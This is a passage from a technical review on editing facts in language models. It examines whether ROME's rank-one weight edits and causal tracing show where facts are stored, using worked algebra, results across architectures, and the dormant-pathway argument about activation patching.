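The choice of layer predicts the other scores less well. It accounts for 27.9% of the variance in ROME's paraphrase scores. Tracing alone accounts for 0.1%, and the two together account for 30.3%. The gain from adding tracing may not support the storage claim, because the regression fits a separate slope for each layer and a negative slope raises $R^2$ just as a positive one does. When Hase and colleagues averaged the rewrite, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, the average had a somewhat negative relation to tracing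 at most layers.

The edited layer accounts for only 1.1% of the variance in the neighbourhood score, and layer and causal tracing together account for 1.5%. The choice of layer therefore makes very little difference to how well ROME preserves neighbouring facts. Preserving a neighbouring fact, such as the Louvre being in Paris, is weak evidence that an edit was made at the right layer.

The best layer to edit also depends on which side effects are counted. Hase and colleagues had the original model write short texts beginning with the subject's name and "is a", then measured how much worse the edited model predicted them. Edits to later layers generally did better on this measure, while edits to earlier layers tended to do better on the others.

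The ceiling is also a finding, because when edits score above 96% at eight layers, they can do only slightly worse at any of those layers where the fact is absent.

### How reliable causal tracing is

The fact-by-fact comparison relies on causal tracing to locate each fact, and tracing results vary with the details of the method. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied three of these details on GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of factual prompts.

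- **Corruption.** Instead of adding noise to "The Eiffel Tower", one can replace it with "The Colosseum". With noise, the MLP effect at the last subject token had a clear peak around layer 16. With replacement, the peak hardly stood out. It was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers were in the window.
- **Metric.** Tracing can measure the probability of the right answer or the gap between the raw scores of the right answer and a wrong one. With noise, the total effect at the last subject token was 1.74 times the effect at the middle subject tokens by probability, but only 0.77 times by raw scores.
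- **Window.** Restoring five MLP layers together gave a peak 1.75 times as high as restoring them one at a time and adding up the effects.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states unlike any that occurred in training. They recommend replacing the subject with a different one where possible, rather than adding noise, but they do not conclude that results from noise are illusory.

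The layer that causal tracing identifies also depends on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three different sentences. The strongest layer was 16 for a prompt ending "is in the middle of", 12 for one ending "in the city of", and 20 for one calling the tower the most iconic structure in the city. These are individual cases, not a statistical test, but the place where a fact is stored should not move by eight layers when someone rephrases the question.

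Errors of this kind would weaken any correlation between tracing and editing, so some of the null result may come from poor measurement. Hase and colleagues tested part of this possibility by repeating the analysis with a window of ten layers, with effects at the last subject token only, with GPT-2 XL instead of GPT-J, and with questions from zsRE. They also replaced tracing with an ablation, setting the MLP outputs at the subject tokens to zero in an otherwise normal run and measuring how much the answer's probability fell. None of these changes produced a useful correlation. They did not try replacing the subject, so that version of the objection remains untested.

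The unreliability of causal tracing does little to support the claim that successful edits show where facts are stored, because ROME's case for the middle layers also depends on tracing. If tracing is too unreliable to count as evidence against a successful edit, it can't be used to identify which layer the edit confirms.

### Setting tracing aside

Even without causal tracing, the success of edits at many layers is a problem for the claim that a successful edit shows where a fact is stored. ROME rewrites most of the same facts at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21 and 25. If success at a layer meant that the layer stored the fact, a typical fact would have to be stored in all eight, and presumably in many of the layers between them. If a fact is stored in only one layer, at least seven of the eight successful edits are at layers that don't store it.

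The first option could hold if models spread each fact across many layers, so that every edit hits part of it. Hase and colleagues tested this on the 74 facts with the most concentrated tracing effects, where no more than three layers besides the strongest reached half of its effect. Tracing was no better at predicting ROME's success on these facts, raising $R^2$ from 0.927 to 0.929. Moreover, if layer 6 holds only a tenth of the evidence for "Paris", replacing that tenth should not be enough to change the answer. An edit that does change it must outweigh the other nine tenths, and an edit that strong might work just as well in a layer that held nothing.

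Because edits succeed at a wide range of layers, Hase and colleagues suggested that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to. They don't explain why so many layers could store it. One possible reason is that ROME's update works on a matrix regardless of what it contained before. Another is that an edit can open a route through the layer that the model does not normally use.

They do credit tracing with pointing to the last subject token as the place to edit, but add that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence for this too.

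A later search over layers suggests that the best place to edit depends more on the model than on the fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B with a variant of ROME, trying every layer for each fact. On CounterFact, editing each fact at its own best layer produced the requested answer 100% of the time in all three models. Editing every fact at one fixed layer did so 98.7% of the time in GPT-2 XL and at least 99.9% of the time in the other two. The best fixed layers were in different parts of different models but were largely the same across datasets.

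One would expect this if edit success depends on a layer's position in the network. The storage claim is consistent with it only if a model stores nearly all its facts in the same layer, or if edits work whether or not they change the layer that stores the fact.

The choice of layer still affects how well an edit works. In the same study, editing randomly chosen layers gave rewrite accuracies of 85% in GPT-2 XL, 96% in LLaMA2-7B and 82% in Gemma3-12B on zsRE. Choosing layers by comparing the training gradients for the old and new answers gave 99%, 96% and 95%. The gap was wider for rephrased questions, with 59% for random layers and 82% for the gradient method in GPT-2 XL. Datta and colleagues also found that tracing chose better layers than chance did, though usually worse ones than their gradient method. Average tracing results are therefore somewhat informative about where to edit. Hase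 and colleagues report that tracing fails to show where to edit individual facts, which are what the storage claim is about.

### Tests in other architectures

GPT-J and GPT-2 XL are both older transformers, so the pattern may not hold in other models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) studies Mamba, a recurrent language model without attention or MLP layers. Each Mamba block has three weight matrices that ROME can treat as a memory. One feeds the part of the block that mixes information across tokens, one controls a gate, and one produces the block's output.

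*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* traced 400 facts by replacing the subject instead of adding noise to it, as Zhang and Nanda recommend. It still found an early site at the last subject token, which is some evidence that the site is not just a product of noise. It then tested ROME on 2,000 CounterFact records at every layer. Edits to any one of the three matrices scored well across a wide range of early and middle layers. If each successful edit revealed where a fact is stored, Mamba would have to store the same facts in all three matrices across many layers.

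Tracing and editing did give similar upper limits for the range of layers where interventions work well. Edits to the gate and output matrices generalised less well after about layer 43, and restoring the vector at the last subject token had little effect after layer 46. A separate experiment, which blocked information flow between tokens, suggested that layers 43 to 48 carry information about the subject to later tokens. Tracing and editing would both show this limit whether the model had stored the fact at layer 5 or layer 30.

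Causal tracing matches edit success closely in one diffusion language model and only weakly in another. These models start with a masked answer and fill in the blanks using the text on both sides. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares average tracing effects with the success of MEMIT edits as a four-layer window moves through the network. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the windows, was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, edits continued to succeed in layers well past the point where tracing effects declined. Inaccurate tracing is unlikely to explain this mismatch, since gradient attribution and ablation each had a correlation of 0.98 with tracing in Dream.

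The agreement in LLaDA is the strongest support for the storage claim among these tests, but it is based on averages across layers, not individual facts. A rank correlation also doesn't measure how much success varies. In three other diffusion models, edits succeeded on 81% to 96% of the edited prompts in every window tested, from layers 0–3 to layers 8–11. Success on paraphrases varied more, from 39% to 67%. In one of the three models, tracing effects were largest at the first subject token, but edits still worked best at the last subject token.

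Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced LLaDA by masking the subject instead of adding noise. With windows of ten layers, the map had an early peak and a late one. When they tested layers one at a time, the late peak broke up into many small contributions, and they regard that peak as an artefact of the window. No single MLP layer recovered more than about 3% of the lost probability, but layers 0 to 8 together recovered 94%. If the fact is anywhere in LLaDA, it seems to be in that block as a whole, so naming a single layer would be too precise.

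*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (Chung, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is the report most favourable to causal tracing. It studies a model that answers spoken prompts and concludes that layers and word positions with larger tracing effects give better edits. However, its comparison of individual layers covers only the three with the largest tracing effects in each of four conditions, so it cannot show whether editing fails where tracing finds little. Even among those three, the ranking by tracing effect often differs from the ranking by editing score. For text layers edited at the last word of the subject, the layer with the largest tracing effect had an overall editing score of 56, while the third-ranked layer had 64.

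*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested edits to a multimodal version of Gemma 3, including edits to layers chosen without regard to tracing. It used a trained network to produce the weight changes, instead of ROME's formula. Edits succeeded 94.8% of the time in the last three layers and 95.2% in layers picked by tracing. The gap was larger on a finer-grained test of generalisation, at 70.9% against 75.0%. The paper's explanation is that edits to the final layers fit only superficial associations. That is a reason to edit earlier layers instead, but it would hold no matter where the model stored the original fact.

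## Why a rank-one update works in a matrix that stores nothing relevant

ROME rewrites most facts at almost any layer, including layers where causal tracing finds little sign of them. This is partly because a rank-one update can change any matrix's output for one chosen input to any vector, whatever the matrix stored before. The edit also relies on earlier layers to supply a key that identifies the subject, and on later layers to turn the new output into an answer.

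### Any matrix can return any value for one key

Take any matrix $W$, any key $k$ that is not all zeros, and any target $v$ of the right length. Define

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^T}{k^T k}$$

Multiplying by $k$ gives

$$W'k = Wk + (v - Wk)\,\frac{k^T k}{k^T k} = v$$

The old contents of $W$ enter the proof only through $Wk$, which cancels, so they affect how large the update has to be but not whether it works.

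For example, let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k = (1, 2, 2), \qquad v = (5, -1)$$

This matrix copies the first two entries of its input and ignores the third, so it returns $(1, 2)$ for $k$. The gap between the target and the current output is $(4, -3)$, and $k^T k$ is 9. The edited matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ -3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 13 & 8 & 8 \\ -3 & 3 & -6 \end{pmatrix}$$

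and it returns $(45, -9)/9 = (5, -1)$ for $k$, as required. The key $(2, 1, -2)$ is at right angles to $k$. The matrix returned $(2, 1)$ for it before the edit and still does.

Now start from a matrix of zeros. The gap is $v$ itself, and the update gives

$$W' = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 10 & 10 \\ -1 & -2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix also returns $(5, -1)$ for $k$, and it still returns zero for the unrelated key $(2, 1, -2)$. The edit is exact even though the matrix held nothing beforehand.

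### What the covariance term changes

ROME's formula also contains $C$, which describes how the layer's keys usually vary. To see what it does, write the update more generally as

$$W' = W + (v - Wk)\,u^T$$

The edited matrix $W + (v - Wk)u^T$ returns $v$ for $k$ whenever $u^T k = 1$. The simple rule uses $u = k/(k^T k)$, while ROME uses $u = C^{-1}k/(k^T C^{-1} k)$. Both satisfy the condition, so $C$ changes the outputs for other keys but not for $k$.

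Suppose the keys in the example vary twice as much along the second coordinate as along the others, so that $C$ has 1, 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then $u = (1/6, 1/12, 1/3)$, and the edited matrix still returns $(5, -1)$ for $k$. But the output for $(2, 1, -2)$ now moves from $(2, 1)$ to $(1, 1.75)$. The output for $(0, 4, -1)$ does not change, whereas the simple rule would have shifted it by two thirds of the gap.

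Meng and colleagues derived their formula by assuming that $W$ was already the best least-squares memory for a set of old key–value pairs, but the formula does not need that assumption. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the same update also solves the problem of making the matrix return $v$ for $k$ while adding as little variance as possible to the layer's output on other inputs. That problem depends on the distribution of the keys but not on any stored values, so the formula would be a sensible choice even if $W$ were not a memory.

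### Where the new answer comes from

ROME finds a vector $v_*$ that leads the model to answer "Rome" before it changes any weights. This is the harder step, since making a matrix return a given vector is easy. The search uses gradient descent through all the later layers, with a trial vector replacing the layer's own output at "Tower", so the error it minimises does not depend on what $W$ returns for the Eiffel Tower.

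Meng and colleagues stop the search early if the error falls to 0.05. The error is the average negative log probability of the new answer plus a non-negative penalty. At that point the model gives "Rome" a probability of about 95% on the search prompts, even though $W$ is still unedited. The rank-one update then only has to make the layer produce the vector by itself.

The search can succeed because the later layers already turn some vectors into "Rome", for instance when the prompt is about the Colosseum. This requires the model to store something about Rome, but the edited layer doesn't need to store anything about the Eiffel Tower.

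The edit's wider effects can also occur without the matrix having stored anything relevant. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond, though the requested edit did not mention the lake. The model already associated Loch Lomond with Scotland, so the new vector only had to activate the model's representation of Scotland at the right place in the computation.

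Makelov and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to editing a matrix with nothing relevant in it. They used GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, on sentences in which two people are together and one gives something to the other. The model has to finish each sentence with the recipient's name. They gave an MLP random weights, scaled so that its outputs were about as large as the real layer-8 MLP's. They then trained a single direction in the random MLP's activations so that swapping in another sentence's value along that direction would push the model towards the wrong name. They added the resulting change to the real MLP's output.

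This weakened the model's preference for the right name more than the same procedure did with the real MLP's weights. Makelov and colleagues take this as a sign that the MLP's position in the network matters more than the information in it. The experiment is indirect evidence about ROME, since it changed activations instead of weights and the answer was a name in the prompt, not a remembered fact.

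### Why one subject is easy to single out

A vector that produces "Rome" is useful only if the layer outputs it for the Eiffel Tower and not for everything else. The key makes this possible by identifying the subject. It need not contain or lead to the subject's location, so even a newly invented tower would have a key.

The key for a subject seems fairly stable across contexts. When Meng and colleagues computed it from the subject's name alone, without averaging over different opening texts, ROME's combined score for rewriting, paraphrases and neighbours fell only from 89.2 to 86.1.

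How much the edit affects another key $k$ depends on the coefficient

$$p(k_*, k) = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The edit shifts the output for a key $k$ by $p$ times the gap $v_* - Wk_*$. The coefficient $p$ is 1 for the edited key $k_*$ and 0 for any key whose output the edit doesn't change.

When keys have many entries, $p$ is usually small. If $C$ is the average of $kk^T$ over the layer's keys, then the average of $p^2$ over those keys is $1/(k_*^T C^{-1} k_*)$. The quantity $k^T C^{-1} k$ averages $d$, the number of entries in a key. If the edited key $k_*$ has this average value, the root mean square of $p$ is $1/\sqrt{d}$. With three entries this is 0.58, so a typical other key would receive more than half of the change. In GPT-2 XL, where keys have 6,400 entries, it is 1/80, or about 1%.

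This average covers all sorts of tokens, most of them unrelated to towers. Similar subjects could overlap much more. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) calculated $p$ for every pair among 128 subjects from CounterFact, in all layers of 11 models. Most values were close to zero, but a minority were far from it, and larger models in the same family generally had less overlap. In the last layer of two Llama models, the angles between keys clustered around 90 degrees after Hu and colleagues rescaled the keys using $C$, but not before. Much of the separation between subjects therefore comes from the covariance term.

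In the exceptions, the key does not identify the subject, so an edit to one subject can also change another. In the first layer of GPT-J, $p$ was 1.00 for Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. After an edit to that layer changed Mayakovsky's native language to French, the model gave French as Bukovsky's too. Hu and colleagues suggest that such pairs have closely related knowledge, but they also found a $p$ of 1.00 for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", which come from different companies.

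A simpler explanation is that each pair of names probably ends in the same token. GPT-J runs the attention and MLP parts of a layer in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token. Any two names with the same last token therefore have identical keys, and any update to that matrix affects both in the same way. An edit in this layer can still change the requested answer, as Hase and colleagues found, but it can't be selective between such names because no earlier layer has combined the parts of each name.

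### How one layer can outweigh the others

Editing one layer can change the answer even when several layers contribute to "Paris", because the residual stream is a sum and an edit can add a much larger term than the layer normally would. Suppose that twelve layers each add one unit in favour of "Paris" over "Rome", and an edit makes one of them add 15 units in favour of "Rome" instead. The other eleven layers still add 11 units in favour of "Paris", so the total is now 4 units in favour of "Rome". If these are units of natural log probability, "Rome" is about 55 times as likely as "Paris".

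Real networks are not this linear, but one of their nonlinear steps helps the edit. The model rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size before each attention or MLP part reads it, so a large addition shrinks everything else in the vector. For example, if the existing vector has length 10 and the edit adds a vector of length 30 at right angles to it, the sum has length of about 31.6. After rescaling, the original contributions are less than a third as large as they would have been without the edit.

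ROME does little to prevent this. The search for $v_*$ includes a light penalty on large values and another on changes to how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", but neither requires the vector to resemble the layer's usual outputs.

ROME's updates can be very large compared with the rest of the matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses singular value decomposition to split edited matrices into rank-one pieces ordered by size. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece pointed in almost the same direction as ROME's update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Removing that piece restored the model's original answer in 87% of cases.

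The largest piece was less dominant in other models. The similarity with it was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3 8B. In Llama 3 8B, removing the largest piece restored 5% of the original answers, and removing the 15 largest restored 80%. A successful reversal also doesn't show that the original fact was in another layer. ROME adds its update to the old matrix, so removing the update also restores whatever the old matrix contributed.

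### Where the guarantee ends

The algebra guarantees that the matrix will return $v$, but whether any $v$ produces the desired answer depends on the layers above. Let $F(z)$ be the probability of "Rome" at the end of the prompt when the edited layer outputs $z$ at "Tower". The edit can work only if $F(z)$ is high for some $z$.

In the last layer, $F$ is constant because no later attention can carry the output at "Tower" to the end of the prompt. Its gradient is therefore zero and gives the search no direction. The edited matrix also operates at the final word, "of", but the key there normally has little overlap with the Eiffel Tower's. This is why ROME fails at layer 28 of GPT-J.

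In the layers just below, an edit comes after attention has done much of its copying from "Tower" to the end of the prompt, so the edit can act only through the attention heads that have yet to read the vector. Gradient descent may still find a vector that works, but that vector may have to be more extreme and so do more damage elsewhere.

Editing at the wrong token causes a different problem. Attention doesn't use later tokens, so the key at the opening word "The" contains no information about "Eiffel Tower". That key is the same for every sentence that starts with "The", and an edit there would make the model place the Louvre in Rome as well. The key at "of" reflects the subject but also the wording of the question, so an edit there may miss a paraphrase or affect other questions with similar wording. Meng and colleagues found both kinds of failure when they took keys from tokens other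 than the last one in the subject.

The best token to edit can differ from the one the model relies on. When GPT-2 XL names the maker of Windows Media Player, causal tracing shows that "Windows" is decisive, rather than the last words of the name. CounterFact includes facts like this, yet ROME nearly always succeeds on it by editing at the last subject token. The edit works if that token has a distinctive key and the change made there can affect the output.

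### From one answer to many

ROME searches for a vector that changes the model's answer to one question about where the Eiffel Tower is. To change the fact more fully, the same vector has to work for every question about the tower's location, and whether it does depends on how later layers use it.

An edit can link a subject to a new fact without making related facts consistent with it. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J to describe the musician Garth Knox as a native of Frankfurt. The model then wrote that his parents were from Frankfurt, but that he was born and raised in Hanover. Makelov and colleagues cite two other 2023 studies, by Cohen and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues, as evidence that edits often fail to change logically related facts.

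Some related questions never produce the edited key, so no choice of $v$ can help. For example, the prompt "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" stops before the name "Space Needle". Meng and colleagues say that the model stores such a fact separately in each direction and that changing both takes two edits. They may be right, but the edit's failure is not evidence of separate storage, because the edit would be just as one-sided if the model used a single record for both directions.

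Each additional key can increase the rank that the update needs. Suppose an editor wants to change the outputs for $n$ linearly independent keys, where the keys are the columns of $K$ and the desired changes are the columns of $R$. The update $D$ has to satisfy $DK = R$. A solution always exists, and its lowest possible rank is the rank of $R$. One key needs only a rank-one update, but a hundred keys with linearly independent changes need rank 100. A rank-one update can change the outputs for many keys, but only by multiples of a single vector.

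### How much a low-rank update can change

Theorems about fine-tuning state this limit for whole networks. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common fine-tuning method that keeps a model's original matrices fixed and trains a low-rank matrix to add to each. In *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zeng and Lee (2023) worked out what rank is enough for the added matrices to turn one network into another.

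In their simplest case, the fixed network is a product of $L$ square matrices with no nonlinear steps, and the target is a single matrix. Let $E$ be the difference between the target and the product. If each layer gets an update of rank at most $R$, and certain matrices are invertible, the smallest achievable error is

$$\sigma_{RL+1}(E)$$

which is the singular value of $E$ in position $RL + 1$, counting from the largest. The match can be exact when $RL$ is at least the rank of $E$. With a single layer and a rank-one update, the network can match the target on every input only if $E$ itself has rank one or less. ROME gets around this limit by fixing the output for just one key.

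For networks with nonlinear steps, Zeng and Lee consider a fixed network of $L$ layers and a target of $\bar{L}$ layers, both of width $D$. They use $M$ fixed layers to imitate each target layer, where $M$ is $L/\bar{L}$ rounded down. Again assuming that certain matrices are invertible, an exact match is possible on a bounded set of inputs if

$$R \geq \left\lceil \max_i \frac{\operatorname{rank}\big(\bar{W}_i - \prod_{l \in P_i} W_l\big)}{M} \right\rceil$$

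Here $\bar{W}_i$ is the matrix of target layer $i$, and $P_i$ is the group of fixed layers that imitates it. The construction also retrains the bias vectors, which are constants added in each layer.

If both networks have random weights, a rank of at least $D/M$ is enough with probability 1. For width 16, four fixed layers and two target layers, this threshold is 8, and in an experiment with these settings the error was nearly zero at rank 8 and above.

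A random network contains nothing about the target, so adapting it successfully is no evidence that its original weights held the function. But the adapters in this result can together have up to about twice as many trainable parameters as the target network, more than enough to hold the function themselves. Zeng and Lee's result for transformers requires a rank of up to half the embedding size, or 800 for GPT-2 XL. It also assumes a transformer without skip connections, and so without a residual stream.

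A ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, consists of one vector with 1,600 entries and one with 6,400. Zeng and Lee's theorems do not imply that such an edit can produce arbitrary new behaviour. The edit works because it only has to make a small change, and the model can already do the other computations that the new behaviour requires.

The theorems also depend on which layers are updated. Zeng and Lee proved that if the first layer of a random network stays fixed, then with probability 1 no retraining of the other layers will make the network match even a one-layer target. One likely reason is that later layers cannot recover information the first layer discarded. A ROME edit has the same problem when its key does not distinguish one subject from another.

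Recent experiments with small adapters suggest that a pretrained model needs far less than the theorems require. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) reports that a rank-one adapter trained for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct recovered 73% to 90% of the reasoning-benchmark performance of full fine-tuning. An adapter with so few parameters can hardly contain a complete method of reasoning, so most of the ability was presumably in the original model.

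In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) changed a single MLP down-projection, the same kind of matrix that ROME edits. They trained models to choose risky gambles, write insecure code or lead a conversation partner into saying a particular word. They then asked the models about these habits and counted how often the answers showed awareness of them. The last two columns are for versions of the word game with different target words.

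| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one adapter, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Higher-rank adapters, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| One fixed vector added to the activations | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The fixed vector is the most informative comparison because the model adds it whatever the input is, without a key or lookup, and it still does at least as well as the rank-one adapter. A rank-one change to a matrix can evidently succeed by shifting the input to later layers by a constant amount, without using the matrix as a memory.

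The layer still matters for such adapters. Bozoukov and colleagues report only the best layer for each task, which was 19 for risky choices and 6 for insecure code, in two different models. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that adapters on one layer often matched or outperformed adapters on all layers. The best layer was 22 for risky choices, 15 for a task about Tokyo and 2 for a task about the function $3x + 2$. The models learned these tasks during the experiment, so the best layer cannot be where they had already stored them. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines the same issue for rank-one tuning of attention heads.

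## How editing can switch on an unused pathway

In GPT-2 XL, an MLP layer's down-projection takes in 6,400 numbers and returns 1,600, so it maps at least 4,800 independent input directions to zero. All the directions a matrix maps to zero form its kernel. An intervention can connect information in the kernel, which the layer normally discards, to an output that normally stays constant. Makelov and colleagues argue that ROME edits can work this way, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could rewrite facts at layers where tracing finds little.

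### Patching along one direction

Activation patching usually replaces a whole internal vector, but it can also replace only the vector's component along one direction. Let $x_E$ be the wide vector inside an MLP at "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in", and $x_C$ the vector at the end of "Colosseum" in "The Colosseum is in". For a direction $v$ of length one, patching from the Colosseum into the Eiffel Tower gives

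$$x' = x_E + (v^T x_C - v^T x_E)\,v$$

The new vector has the Colosseum's component along $v$ and is otherwise the same as the Eiffel Tower's vector. If the model now answers "Rome", that is only weak evidence that this layer represents the landmark's city along $v$.

Researchers often look for $v$ with distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). DAS uses gradient descent to find directions that, when patched, change the model's output as intended.

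A patch along $v$ works only if the two prompts differ along $v$ (otherwise the term in brackets is zero) and a change along $v$ can affect the output. A direction that the model uses to recall the city would have both properties. But the sum of two directions can also have both, even if the prompts differ along only one of them and only the other can affect the output.

### Two directions that do nothing alone

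Suppose the wide vector has two entries. The first differs between the subjects but lies in the kernel, so it doesn't affect the layer's output. The layer adds 1.5 times the second entry to the model's score for "Rome" over "Paris", but this entry is zero for both subjects, which makes it a dormant pathway. The two subjects' vectors are $x_E = (-2, 0)$ and $x_C = (2, 0)$, and the rest of the model scores "Paris" 2 units above "Rome".

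Now patch along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The components along $v$ are $-\sqrt{2}$ for the Eiffel Tower and $\sqrt{2}$ for the Colosseum, so the difference is $2\sqrt{2}$ and

$$x' = (-2, 0) + 2\sqrt{2}\,\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (-2, 0) + (2, 2) = (0, 2)$$

The second entry is now 2, which adds 3 units for "Rome" and puts "Rome" ahead by 1. Neither prompt produces a non-zero second entry by itself.

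Three other patches in the same layer have no effect on the output. Patching only the first entry gives $(2, 0)$. Patching only the second leaves the vector unchanged, because that entry is zero for both prompts. Replacing the whole vector with the Colosseum's also gives $(2, 0)$, so patching the whole vector has less effect than patching along one direction.

If $v$ makes an angle $\alpha$ with the first axis, the patch changes the second entry by $4\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$, which is largest at 45 degrees. An optimiser that maximises the effect will therefore tend to mix the two parts equally.

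This suggests testing real models by removing the kernel part of $v$, patching along what is left, and checking whether the effect survives. Makelov and colleagues did this in GPT-2 Small on a task where the model names who receives a gift. They patched between sentences that mention the two people in opposite orders, and measured what percentage of the right name's lead over the wrong one each patch removed. If a patch removes more than 100%, the wrong name leads on average.

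| What the patch replaces | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The entire vector | −8% | 123.6% |
| The DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The DAS direction without its kernel part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The kernel part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. The direction's two parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the predicted equal mix. In the residual stream, removing the kernel part makes little difference. (No direction there is in the kernel of everything downstream, so the test used the kernel of three attention heads that rely on the order of the names.)

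### Changing facts in GPT-2 XL

For factual recall, Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts from CounterFact, covering eight relations, that GPT-2 XL recalls correctly. For each pair, they trained a direction in an MLP's wide vector at the last subject token, so that patching along it from the first subject's prompt into the second's would change the model's answer to the first subject's object.

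Patches along these directions often changed the answer. The effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the kernel part, and replacing the entire MLP activation barely changed the gap between the right and wrong objects. The kernel part of each direction also pointed in a similar direction to the difference between the two subjects' activations. We would expect this from the two-entry example, with the kernel part distinguishing the subjects and the dormant part changing the output.

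The comparison shows that the change of answer doesn't measure what the layer normally contributes, because the patch's effect is larger than that tiny contribution. These layers may still store facts despite the whole-activation result. Restoring a single MLP output also did little in causal tracing, and a fact spread over ten layers would produce the same null result.

### From patches to weight edits and back

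A patch changes the activation for one run, while ROME changes the weights for good. But at the token in question the two can do the same thing. With $W$ as the down-projection, the patch along $v$ changes the layer's output by

$$a = (v^T x_C - v^T x_E)\,Wv$$

Now suppose we edit the matrix to $W' = W + ab^T$, where $b$ is any vector with $b^T x_E = 1$. For the input $x_E$, the edited layer returns $Wx_E + a$, as the patched layer did. If $b$ is proportional to $C^{-1}x_E$, this is ROME's formula with $x_E$ as the key. So for every one-direction patch, there is a rank-one edit with the same effect at that token.

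In the two-entry example, $W$ is the single row $(0, 1.5)$ and $a$ is 3. With $C$ as the identity matrix, $b$ is $(-0.5, 0)$ and the edited row is $(-1.5, 1.5)$. The first entry used to have no weight, and now it has as much as the second. (The edit also pushes the Colosseum away from "Rome" by 3 units, because with so few entries its key is the exact opposite of the Eiffel Tower's.)

The edit applies at every token and the patch at only one, so they could still affect the final answer differently. Makelov and colleagues converted their fact patches into edits and found negligible differences between the two.

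The reverse direction works only approximately. A patch along a vector of length one cannot produce changes as large as ROME's, so Makelov and colleagues used a looser intervention that replaces $x$ with $x - (v^T x)v$ and lets $v$ have any length. This adds $-(v^T x)Wv$ to the layer's output, where ROME adds $(b^T x)a$. The best match has the form

$$v = \alpha W^{+}a + u, \qquad Wu = 0$$

Here $W^{+}a$ is a vector that $W$ maps to $a$, $\alpha$ is a scaling factor, and $u$ lies in the kernel. The first term determines what the intervention writes to the residual stream. The second term doesn't affect that output, so the optimiser can set it to make $v^T x$ large for the Eiffel Tower and small for other subjects.

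In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, this intervention closely matched ROME in its rewrite scores, the inputs it responded to, and how much it disturbed the layer's other outputs. Without $u$, every rewrite score was below 0.001, so the approximation depends on the kernel to recognise the subject.

One small limitation is that the range of layers starts just above layer 18, where Meng and colleagues made their GPT-2 XL edits. Makelov and colleagues also did not test whether their intervention carries over to paraphrases or related facts. The equivalence describes only how an edit operates, and a layer that did store the fact would allow the same edit. The result therefore shows that an edit can work in a layer that doesn't store the fact, but not that the fact was absent from any particular layer.

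Makelov and colleagues concede that using a dormant pathway is not a defect in an edit. An edit is meant to change the model and can use any route that works, whereas a patch is meant to show how the model normally works and is misleading if it creates a new route to the output. It is a mistake, though, to take an edit's success as evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

### Why these directions should be common

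Suppose one component of a model writes a feature into the residual stream, a later component reads it, and an MLP layer between them plays no role in the task. Makelov and colleagues still expect the MLP's wide vector to contain a misleading direction, for two reasons.

The first is that the down-projection has full rank in the models they checked, so changing the wide vector can produce any desired change in the residual stream, including the one that the later component responds to.

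The second is that the wide vector contains information about the feature whether or not the layer uses it. The up-projection brings the feature in from the residual stream, and the nonlinearity mostly preserves the separation between its values, even within the kernel. Makelov and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Small on ordinary web text by comparing the geometry of activations before the nonlinearity with the geometry of their kernel components after it. A linear fit gave an $R^2$ of around 0.8 or more in every layer except the first.

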